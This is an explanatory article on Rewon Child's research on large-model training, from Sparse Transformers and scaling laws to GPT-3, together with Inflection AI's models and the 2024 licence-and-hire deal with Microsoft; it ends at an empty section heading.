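# Rewon Child at Inflection AI and the 2024 move to Microsoft AI

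## Child's research on training large models, 2019 to 2022

Rewon Child is a machine-learning researcher who works on training large neural networks, mostly language models. At OpenAI, he co-wrote the papers that introduced GPT-2 and GPT-3. He later joined the founding team of the start-up Inflection AI, and in 2024 Microsoft hired him and his Inflection colleagues to form a new division, Microsoft AI.

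On his undated personal homepage, Child describes his aim as making machines "more helpful through unsupervised learning that scales". Unsupervised learning means learning from data that nobody has labelled, and a method scales if it keeps improving with more data and computing power. He lists the Sparse Transformer, which he developed with collaborators at OpenAI; his co-authorship of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Image GPT; his work on "very deep VAEs"; and two larger projects, MT-NLG and PaLM. He says little about what he did on each, so the best evidence of his role is in the papers' author lists and contribution notes.

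A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Researchers measure the computation used in a training run in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

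### The Sparse Transformer and very deep VAEs

The GPT models are Transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017 and whose central operation is attention. For every position in a sequence, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Each of the n positions needs up to n comparisons, so the computation grows as n², and doubling the length of the sequence quadruples it.

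In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) looked for a form of attention that required less computation. They first inspected a 128-layer network trained with full attention on small images. Most of its layers gave significant weight to only a few positions, which suggested that much of the computation was unnecessary. But several layers drew on the whole image, or on different places for different images, and no pattern chosen in advance can reproduce that. They therefore had to test whether a fixed pattern would hurt performance.

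Child and his coauthors tried two patterns that each split attention into two steps. In the strided pattern, the first step compares a position with the previous l positions, and the second compares it with every l-th position before it, where l is close to the square root of the sequence length n. If l is 128, position 1,000 has no direct link to position 700, but in the second step it draws on position 744, which already drew on position 700 in the first. Information from any earlier position can reach any later one this way. Each step needs only about √n comparisons per position, so the total number of comparisons grows as n√n.

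Strided attention suits images, where the pixel directly above is always the same distance back in the sequence. Text has no such regularity, so the paper uses the fixed pattern instead, which divides the sequence into blocks. Each position attends to its own block and to the last few positions of every earlier block, which come to act as summaries. One summary position per block was too few, so Child and colleagues used 8, 16 or 32, which took somewhat more computation.

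For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, full attention makes 16,384² comparisons, or about 268 million. The sparse version compares each token with about 128 others, the square root of the sequence length, for a total of about 2.1 million, which is 128 times fewer. This rough count ignores constant factors. In a language model, a position may use only earlier positions, which halves the work of full attention, and the sparse version needs two layers to connect every position to all earlier ones. An exact count gives about 3.2 million comparisons for two strided layers and 268 million for two full layers, a factor of about 85.

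Fewer comparisons do not help unless the hardware can exploit them, and a good part of the paper is engineering:

- Recomputation: the software discards the attention weights after using them and calculates them again when it needs them to adjust the parameters. This costs time but saves a great deal of memory. By itself it allowed networks with hundreds of layers and full attention to train on sequences of 16,384.
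- Block-sparse kernels: these are low-level programs for graphics processors (GPUs) that gather the required positions into dense blocks, which a GPU handles efficiently. They also skip every comparison with a later position.
- Mixed precision: the system stores parameters as 32-bit numbers but does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits, which the GPUs of the time could do much faster.

The measured speedup was far below a factor of 85, since attention is only part of a network's computation. On Wikipedia text, which the models read as raw bytes in sequences of 12,288, a training step with the fixed pattern took 42% as long as one with full attention. Its loss was also slightly lower, at 0.99 bits per byte against 1.00. The strided pattern did badly on the same text, at 1.13. On small images, strided attention did best, followed by full attention and then fixed attention. Child and colleagues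 could not say whether sparse patterns sometimes beat full attention because they suited the data or because full attention was harder to optimise. They also trained on audio sequences of more than a million steps, but only with a model of 3 million parameters, and its output was poor.

A Sparse Transformer still generates its output one token at a time, which is slow for images. Child, still at OpenAI, addressed this limitation in a single-author paper, *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (2020). A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from hidden variables, which in this design are arranged in layers from coarse to fine. It can then produce all the pixels together. Earlier VAEs, however, had fitted image data less well than models that work pixel by pixel.

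Child argued that earlier VAEs did worse than pixel-by-pixel models because they were too shallow. A VAE with as many layers as the image has values can imitate a pixel-by-pixel model exactly, because its hidden variables can copy the pixels. That would take 3,072 layers for a 32 × 32 colour image, and earlier VAEs had at most 30. If images have a simpler hidden structure, far fewer layers should be enough. To test this, he kept the network at 41 million parameters and varied only how many layers depended on one another. The loss fell steadily, from 4.30 with 3 layers to 3.95 with 48. His full models, with up to 78 layers, beat the PixelCNN, a standard pixel-by-pixel model, on every benchmark he tried, and generated samples thousands of times faster. The Sparse Transformer has better published scores than his models on both image sets that the two papers share, including 3.44 against 3.52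 bits on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 ten researchers, Child among them, published a paper that shaped how laboratories spent their computing budgets for the next two years. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss follows simple power laws. When data and training time are not the limit, the law for model size is

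L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and for computing. The gains are small and they diminish, but the trend held over several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could forecast a large run from cheap small ones. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

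The paper also gives a rule for estimating training compute that is still in use. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for a run over D tokens.

For a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". They found that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as large and trained on less than twice as much text.

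Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led this research. The contribution note credits Child, Tom Brown, Scott Gray and Alec Radford with the optimised Transformer implementation, the software that ran the experiments. It does not credit Child with the analysis or the advice on model size.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and their statements on risk

GPT-2 came out a year before the scaling laws, and Child was the third of six authors on its paper. OpenAI introduced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) as a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company withheld the full model over "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one. It then published larger versions in stages, leaving time between releases to study the risks and benefits. When OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, it said the release would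 help others detect GPT-2's output and offered the staged process as a test case for future developers.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The loss stayed close to the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. The main finding was that the largest model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. It scored 64.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA with no examples and 71.2% with several.

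The GPT-3 paper credits Child and Mark Chen with an early version of the model-parallel strategy, the method for splitting one model across many GPUs. It also credits Child and Scott Gray with the Sparse Transformer. GPT-3's layers alternate between full attention and a sparse pattern in which each position attends only to nearby positions.

Sparse attention probably saved little computation in GPT-3. By the formula in *Scaling Laws*, the part of the computation that depends on sequence length is about 1.4% of the total per token for GPT-3, which reads at most 2,048 tokens at once. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), which covers the design of the open model BLOOM, reports negligible savings from sparse attention above 100 billion parameters, and the BLOOM team used full attention throughout. Sparse attention is worthwhile when sequences are long, and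 recent work such as *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) pursues it for that purpose.

Brown and colleagues discuss possible harms at length, listing misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses. OpenAI had been watching forums where people discuss such schemes, and since the spring of 2019 it had found few experiments with language models and no successful deployments. The authors judged the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors "not immediate", but expected models to eventually become reliable enough to interest malicious users.

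"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported simple tests for bias. Given a prompt such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Words around "Black" had the lowest sentiment score of any racial term in five of seven models, and words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The paper called the analysis preliminary and warned that its prompts had steered the models towards race.

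None of this is evidence of Child's own views. According to the contribution list, Ariel Herbert-Voss did the threat analysis, Sandhini Agarwal did the bias analysis, and Jack Clark led both. The list names ten people who wrote the paper, and Child is not one of them.

### MT-NLG, PaLM and Chinchilla's correction

By January 2022 Child had a different employer. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary et al., 2022) lists him under NVIDIA, which built the model, MT-NLG, with Microsoft. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3.

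Most of the difficulty in training MT-NLG was fitting it onto the hardware. Training needs about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so MT-NLG needed over 10 terabytes, and each GPU had 80 gigabytes. The team combined three ways of dividing the work. They split every layer across the 8 GPUs of one server, where connections are fastest, because this kind of splitting needs the most communication. They spread the 105 layers over 35 of these 8-GPU groups, which pass results from one to the next. One copy of the model therefore took up 280 GPUs, and the team ran several copies side by side on different text. In tests on up to 3,360 GPUs, the system reached 36% to 40% of the hardware's theoretical peak speed.

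Child says he collaborated on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, and on MT-NLG to apply these techniques on larger supercomputers. He does not say what his part was.

MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. This was consistent with the advice of 2020, but within two months a team at Google's DeepMind had shown that advice to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between parameters and tokens. In one, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of different sizes within it, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. In practice this means about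 20 tokens per parameter.

The team then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and MT-NLG on a wide range of tasks and took less compute to run. Karen Simonyan, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, also co-founded Inflection.

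| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two studies to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each point in training. The 2020 study used the same schedule length for every run. Measuring results partway through a long schedule makes a short run look worse than it would with a schedule matched to its length. They also noted that most of the models in the 2020 study were very small.

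Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the schedule was a minor factor and attributed most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. The 2020 paper left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model's total. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's results with the 2020 paper's counting and model sizes, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. This seems the better explanation, since it reproduces the mistaken number.

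Developers now deliberately train models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters calls for, because a smaller model with more training costs less to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the amount given by that ratio, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

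The 2020 paper's formula for the loss made the effects of model size and data depend on each other, whereas Chinchilla's adds them separately. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found that the separate version makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. They restored this dependence by adding one exponent. For runs larger than any used in the fit, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's.

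## Inflection AI and its models, 2022 to early 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced Inflection AI in March 2022 on the website of Greylock, the venture capital firm that incubated it. His co-founders were Reid Hoffman, a Greylock partner who had earlier co-founded LinkedIn, and Karen Simonyan, who had led DeepMind's work on scaling up deep learning and became Inflection's chief scientist. Suleyman argued that people had always had to learn the language of machines, and that machines would now come to understand human language.

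Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It described its mission as making personal AIs available to every person in the world. It raised $225 million in early 2022 from Greylock, Microsoft, Bill Gates and others, and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, when the chipmaker NVIDIA joined the investors. The second round valued the company at $4 billion, according to a single unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* describes the investment as a mix of cash and cloud computing credit. Microsoft also supplied Inflection with cloud computing, and NVIDIA supplied it with GPUs.

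In May 2022 CNBC reported, citing LinkedIn, that Child and Maarten Bosma had joined Inflection in April. It described both as former researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Child writes on his homepage that he was "on the founding team", which does not make him a co-founder. CNBC had used the same phrase in March 2022 for two other early employees, Heinrich Kuttler from Meta and Joe Fenton from Google. Neither Child nor CNBC gives his job title, and there appears to be no public talk, interview or post from 2022 to early 2024 in which he describes his work. The record for those two years is the company's and is mostly about its models.

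### Pi

Inflection released its first product, the chatbot Pi (short for "personal intelligence"), in May 2023. Inflection designed Pi for supportive conversation and friendly advice, by text or voice. It was free on the web, on phones and through messaging services such as WhatsApp.

Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Inflection had not designed Pi for generality, which made it "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe". His longer-term goal, according to Fortune, was still a personal digital assistant. Pi ran on an in-house model, but Suleyman said Inflection had more advanced ones it had not released, as Konrad reported in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi* (2023).

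### Inflection-1

A month later Inflection AI described the model behind Pi in a seven-page memo, *Inflection-1* (2023). Most of the memo consists of benchmark scores, and the comparisons depend on what Inflection called compute classes. The first class contains models pretrained with no more FLOPs than Google's PaLM 540B, a limit of roughly 3 × 10²⁴, or about ten times what GPT-3 used. The second contains all models above that limit. Where a developer had not published its training compute, Inflection guessed, and it put GPT-3.5 in the first class and GPT-4 in the second.

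Some grouping by training compute is reasonable, since the scaling laws predict that a model trained with more compute will do better. But the first class has only an upper limit, and Chinchilla used less than a fifth of it. Inflection placed its own model in this class without saying how much compute it used, so readers of the memo could not tell how much of the model's lead over Chinchilla came from better training and how much from more compute.

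The memo covers more than a dozen benchmarks. Three representative ones are MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write a working Python function from a description. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Compute class | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Second | 86.4 | 92.0 | 67.0 |
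| PaLM 2-L | Second | 78.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Inflection-1 | First | 72.7 | 62.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | First (a guess) | 70.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| PaLM 540B | First | 69.3 | 56.6 | 26.2 |
| Chinchilla | First | 67.5 | – | – |
| LLaMA 65B | First | 63.4 | 50.9 | 23.7 |

Inflection called its model the best in its class and third overall, behind PaLM 2-L and GPT-4. Its lead was modest and did not extend to every test. GPT-3.5 was clearly better at writing code, a skill Inflection said it had not tried to improve because its products did not need it. PaLM 540B scored 85.1 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, compared with 83.3 for Inflection-1. PaLM 2-M, a smaller version of PaLM 2, was within half a point of Inflection-1 on all three tests where the memo has comparable scores for both.

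These scores are for the pretrained model, and the memo contains no measurements of Pi. Before releasing Pi, Inflection trained the model further to follow human preferences and the company's safety policy, and it wrote that this enhanced some abilities and suppressed others. Inflection-1 might have scored a few points higher after this training, since other researchers had found that such training can raise benchmark scores.

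Inflection withheld the architecture, dataset and training procedure as proprietary. It said only that it had used a large dataset and "thousands" of H100s, NVIDIA's leading GPU for AI at the time. Without a parameter count or a token count, outsiders could not use the 6ND rule to estimate the training compute. In October 2023, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness. Inflection-1 scored 21, and only Amazon's model scored lower.

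The memo also names no authors and has no contribution list like GPT-3's, only a shared email address. Nothing in it supports crediting Child with any part of the training run, though his experience with large runs makes it plausible that he worked on this one.

### The cluster and the MLPerf result

When Inflection announced its funding in June 2023, it also said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 GPUs with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. It gave the cluster's combined speed as 22 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ per GPU.

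Part of this cluster already existed, and the partners had tested it on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to complete a standard training task. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) reports a time of 11 minutes on more than 3,500 H100s, the fastest result for training a large language model. NVIDIA gives the exact number as 3,584 and says that Inflection co-developed the cluster and CoreWeave operated it. Inflection called the result a joint submission by all three companies, but NVIDIA lists only itself and CoreWeave as submitters. NVIDIA also reports that going from 768 to 3,584 GPUs kept 89% of the ideal speedup, which is good because GPUs in large groups tend to lose time waiting for one another.

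The eleven-minute record covers only a small part of the training for a model of GPT-3's size. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Shatters MLPerf Benchmarks With H100 GPUs*, describes the task as training a 175-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. NVIDIA soon cut the time to 3.9 minutes using 10,752 H100s, according to its *Acing the Test*.

### Inflection-2

On 22 November 2023 the company announced its next model. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) gives more detail about computing than the earlier memo. The training run used 5,000 H100s and about 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly three times the limit of the first compute class. It used 8-bit mixed precision, whereas the Sparse Transformer had used 16-bit. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are less precise, so the system keeps higher precision where rounding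 errors would do damage.

Inflection did not publish the length of the run, but its figures allow an estimate. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. No system reaches its peak, and the share that Inflection achieved is unknown. If it was 40%, which is purely an assumption, then

5,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

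The MLPerf result suggests that 40% may be optimistic. By the 6ND rule, training a 175-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOPs. Finishing that in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 GPUs means about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, or 22% of the 8-bit peak. At that speed, the Inflection-2 run would have taken about 52 days. A short benchmark is a poor guide to a long run that engineers have had time to tune, so the run probably took between four and eight weeks.

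The model's size is harder to estimate because Inflection published neither its parameter count nor its number of training tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOPs would correspond to about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. But Inflection said it had designed the model to be cheap to run, which would favour fewer parameters and more text. It also said that Inflection-2 was "multiple times larger" than Inflection-1, yet faster and cheaper to serve because of newer GPUs and better software.

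Inflection planned to train larger models on all 22,000 GPUs. At the assumed 40% utilization, the full cluster could have repeated the Inflection-2 training run in about a week. In an appeal to job applicants, the company wrote about scaling "100x from here". A run 100 times the size of Inflection-2's, or 10²⁷ FLOPs, would have taken the whole cluster nearly two years.

In its announcement, Inflection called Inflection-2 "the second most capable LLM [large language model] in the world today". It compared the model with Meta's LLaMA-2, xAI's Grok-1, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Inflection measured its own model but took the rivals' scores from their developers, leaving a blank where a developer had reported none, so nobody ran all the models under the same conditions.

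Inflection-2 beat Claude 2's published MMLU score, even though Claude 2 had been allowed to reason in writing before answering and Inflection-2 had not. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, Inflection-2 scored 89.0 and GPT-4 scored 95.3, but OpenAI had used a private set of questions, and Inflection acknowledged that the results were not directly comparable. Inflection said Inflection-2 beat the largest version of PaLM 2, which it put in the same compute class, on most but not all of the standard benchmarks.

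By the developers' own figures, Inflection-2 came second to GPT-4 on MMLU and did well on a set of similar academic tests. These results do not establish a world ranking, because other laboratories may have had stronger models that they had not released, as Suleyman had said of his own company in May. The scores were again for a pretrained model, which Inflection had yet to adapt for Pi. The announcement again names no individuals, and its suggested citation gives the author as "Inflection AI".

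### Inflection-2.5

Inflection AI released Inflection-2.5, its last model of this period, on 7 March 2024, less than two weeks before Microsoft hired most of its staff. According to the company's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Inflection-1 had reached 72% with about 4%. This time the company tested the model that Pi was using, but without the web search that Pi's users had.

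The first of these percentages is an average of scores relative to GPT-4's, and it depends heavily on the choice of tests. In the 2023 memo, Inflection-1's score was 84% of GPT-4's on MMLU but only 53% on HumanEval. Calculating the second percentage requires knowing how much compute GPT-4 took. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, remarked that he "wasn't aware" this was public knowledge, and Inflection gave no source for it.

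The company's figures can be checked against each other by assuming that Inflection-2.5 took about the same compute as Inflection-2, although the company did not say so. GPT-4 would then have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and Inflection-1 about 10²⁴. That would put Inflection-1 well inside the first compute class, with less than half of PaLM 540B's compute and less than twice Chinchilla's. Its 2023 scores would then look rather better than the memo could show.

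Inflection tested its own model and took some of GPT-4's coding scores from outside sources, including a leaderboard entry from May 2023, so part of the comparison was with a ten-month-old version of GPT-4. On a graduate entrance exam in physics, Inflection-2.5 matched the 85th percentile of human test-takers when it answered each question eight times and the most common answer counted. Inflection excluded some of the questions with images.

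While using MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, Inflection's staff found that nearly a quarter of its reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had wrong reference answers or flawed questions. They corrected the errors and published the new version.

By the company's count, Pi by then had one million daily and six million monthly users, and an average conversation lasted 33 minutes. If Inflection-2.5 was as good as claimed, it also had more comparable competitors than its predecessor. Willison named Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large as other models that had reached GPT-4's class, when no others had a month earlier.

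### Safety commitments

Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) warned that within a decade an AI might quickly surpass people at "every conceivable cognitive task", and said that keeping such systems under meaningful human control was the great challenge. The company published it on 21 July 2023, the day it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making safety pledges to the US government. Inflection later said it had been the first to sign. The pledges were voluntary, as stated in the title of the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

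That autumn the British government prepared an international summit on AI safety and asked leading developers to set out their policies in nine areas, which it listed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Inflection's answer, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), is the fullest account of its practices. A safety team independent of the product and technical teams reviewed each model before launch and could delay or stop a release. Outside experts also tried to make the models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They included mental health professionals, whose expertise was relevant because people confided in Inflection's chatbot. Another group looked at whether the models could help someone create a biological threat, and the company was extending this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

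Staff monitored Pi around the clock for misuse, and the company invited security researchers to report flaws through a closed pilot scheme. Little is public about Inflection's training data, but according to the policy, it came mainly from the same public datasets that other developers used. The company's lawyers and chief executive reviewed all of it.

All of this is the company's own description, and the policy includes no test results. In the Inflection-1 memo, Inflection had promised a separate memo on safety. Four months later it still called a technical safety paper its next milestone, and said it was working towards publishing safety documentation with every new model. The announcement of Inflection-2, three weeks after the policy, has one paragraph on safety, with no measurements. When Inflection announced Inflection-2.5, it credited Pi with "extraordinary safety standards" but reported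 no safety tests.

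## The March 2024 deal with Microsoft and its aftermath

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders. Most of the staff went with them. Microsoft paid for a licence to Inflection's technology but did not buy the company, which continued under new management. This arrangement is known as a licence-and-hire deal.

### The announcements and who moved

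In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), told employees about a new organisation called Microsoft AI, which would develop the company's AI assistant, Copilot, and its other consumer AI products. Suleyman became its chief executive and Simonyan its chief scientist. Nadella also put the existing teams for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser under Suleyman, so the people from Inflection were only one part of the new division.

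Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), published the same day, presents the change as a turn towards business customers. It introduces Sean White as the new chief executive and says that Hoffman, the third co-founder, will stay on the board. It mentions no payment and no departures besides Suleyman's and Simonyan's.

Nadella wrote that "several members" of the Inflection team were joining Microsoft, and Suleyman also wrote of "several" teammates. Engadget's *Microsoft hires DeepMind cofounder to lead its new consumer AI division* (2024) suggests that Suleyman's wording may have been an understatement. Bass (2024) had already reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* that Microsoft was hiring most of the staff. Inflection had 70 employees and would not disclose how many were staying, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After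 Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Britain's competition regulator later concluded that "almost all" of the team had moved, but removed the exact number from its published decision.

Neither company's announcement names Child, and press reports of the deal do not appear to either. Besides the two founders, the press reports name Jordan Hoffmann, the first author of the Chinchilla paper. Jackson (2024), in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*, lists Hoffmann among those who moved and describes him as the head of Microsoft's AI hub in London. The evidence for Child's move is his own homepage, where he writes, "We were hired by Microsoft to form a new division". This suggests that he was in the first group to go, but he gives no date or job title.

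### The terms and the price

The fullest official account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It sets out five elements of the deal, but the CMA removed all the sums before publication. The amounts in the last column below come from press reports. The first two are from Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*, and the third is from Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*.

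| Element | What it did, according to the CMA | Sum, according to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Gave almost all of Inflection's staff new contracts at Microsoft | – |
| Licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's existing intellectual property, without exclusive rights | $620 million |
| Waiver | Bound Inflection and its shareholders not to bring claims over the hiring | About $30 million |
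| Credit line | Increased the money Inflection could borrow from Microsoft and lifted limits on its use | $140 million line, renegotiated |
| Transition services | Had some of the former staff give Inflection technical support for a time | – |

The waiver had to come first because Microsoft's job offers were conditional on it. The CMA also cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, six days before Inflection released Inflection-2.5. The companies were probably well into negotiations when that model came out.

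The licence and the waiver add up to the widely quoted total of $650 million. The Information first reported this total, citing a person involved in the transaction. Bloomberg and Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* also each cited one unnamed person. All three may have had the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. The only official figure comes from the German competition authority. Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) puts the value of the deal above €400 million, which is consistent with the press reports.

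Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. It said it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had Copilot. The Information describes the licence as a way to sell Inflection's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The licence could serve both purposes, but if Microsoft's account to the regulator is right, much of the $620 million in effect paid for the team.

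The CMA found that Microsoft had also acquired computing clusters through the deal, but withheld the details. Bloomberg reported that Inflection, now with far fewer staff, was trying to give up some of its computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider.

Inflection used the licence fee to help repay its investors. According to Maginative, those in the first major round were to receive 1.5 times their investment and those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023 were to receive 1.1 times. They also kept their shares. If the first round was the $225 million that Inflection raised in 2022, paying everyone at these rates would have cost

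1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1,300 million ≈ $1.77 billion

which is nearly three times what Microsoft reportedly paid. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the rest came from cash on hand. But Inflection would have needed about $1.1 billion in cash, after raising only about $1.5 billion, some of it as cloud credit, and spending two years training models. It seems more likely that some investors did not receive the full amount in cash. Reuters says only that the fee was going to Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors".

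### Why the two companies made the deal

Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model. Microsoft argued to the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models because Pi had too few users. Yet Inflection had committed to its large GPU cluster and training ever larger models. Someone whose name the CMA redacted told the regulator that the deal let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's financial resources, while the rest of Inflection turned to business customers.

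Microsoft told GeekWire that the agreements had let it "build a team capable of accelerating Microsoft Copilot". It may also have wanted people who could train its own large models. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. Inflection's staff had just trained a model that they said was close to GPT-4. But this motive is an inference, and Nadella told employees that the OpenAI partnership was Microsoft's most important and that Microsoft would keep building products on OpenAI's models. The CMA removed most of Microsoft's explanation of its strategy from the published decision.

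Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money, and Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies. His firm, Greylock, was one of the investors that Inflection was repaying.

### The complaint about merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies in the United States must report large acquisitions to the government before completing them. The authorities can then investigate and sue to block the deal. Critics say licence-and-hire deals achieve much the same result as an acquisition while avoiding this review. Microsoft told GeekWire it was confident it had complied with the Act.

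Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), put the case against these deals in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They call the practice "reverse acqui-hiring" and describe a series of transactions that followed Microsoft's:

- Amazon and Adept, June 2024
- Google and Character.AI, August 2024
- Meta and Scale AI, June 2025
- Google and Windsurf, July 2025
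- NVIDIA and Groq, December 2025, for $20 billion

The senators argue that such deals concentrate the industry among a few companies, which could raise prices and stifle innovation. They also cite a federal rule that requires regulators to judge a transaction by its substance and disregard any device meant to avoid the duty to report. Their main example of harm is Scale AI, which cut 200 jobs within weeks of its deal and lost its largest customer, Google. They offer no comparable evidence about Inflection.

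In its defence, Microsoft told the CMA that the employees had resigned individually and that hiring from other companies is part of a free labour market. This argument is convincing for ordinary recruitment but less so here, because an ordinary employer does not pay the other company and its shareholders for a waiver before making offers to the whole staff.

### The British decision

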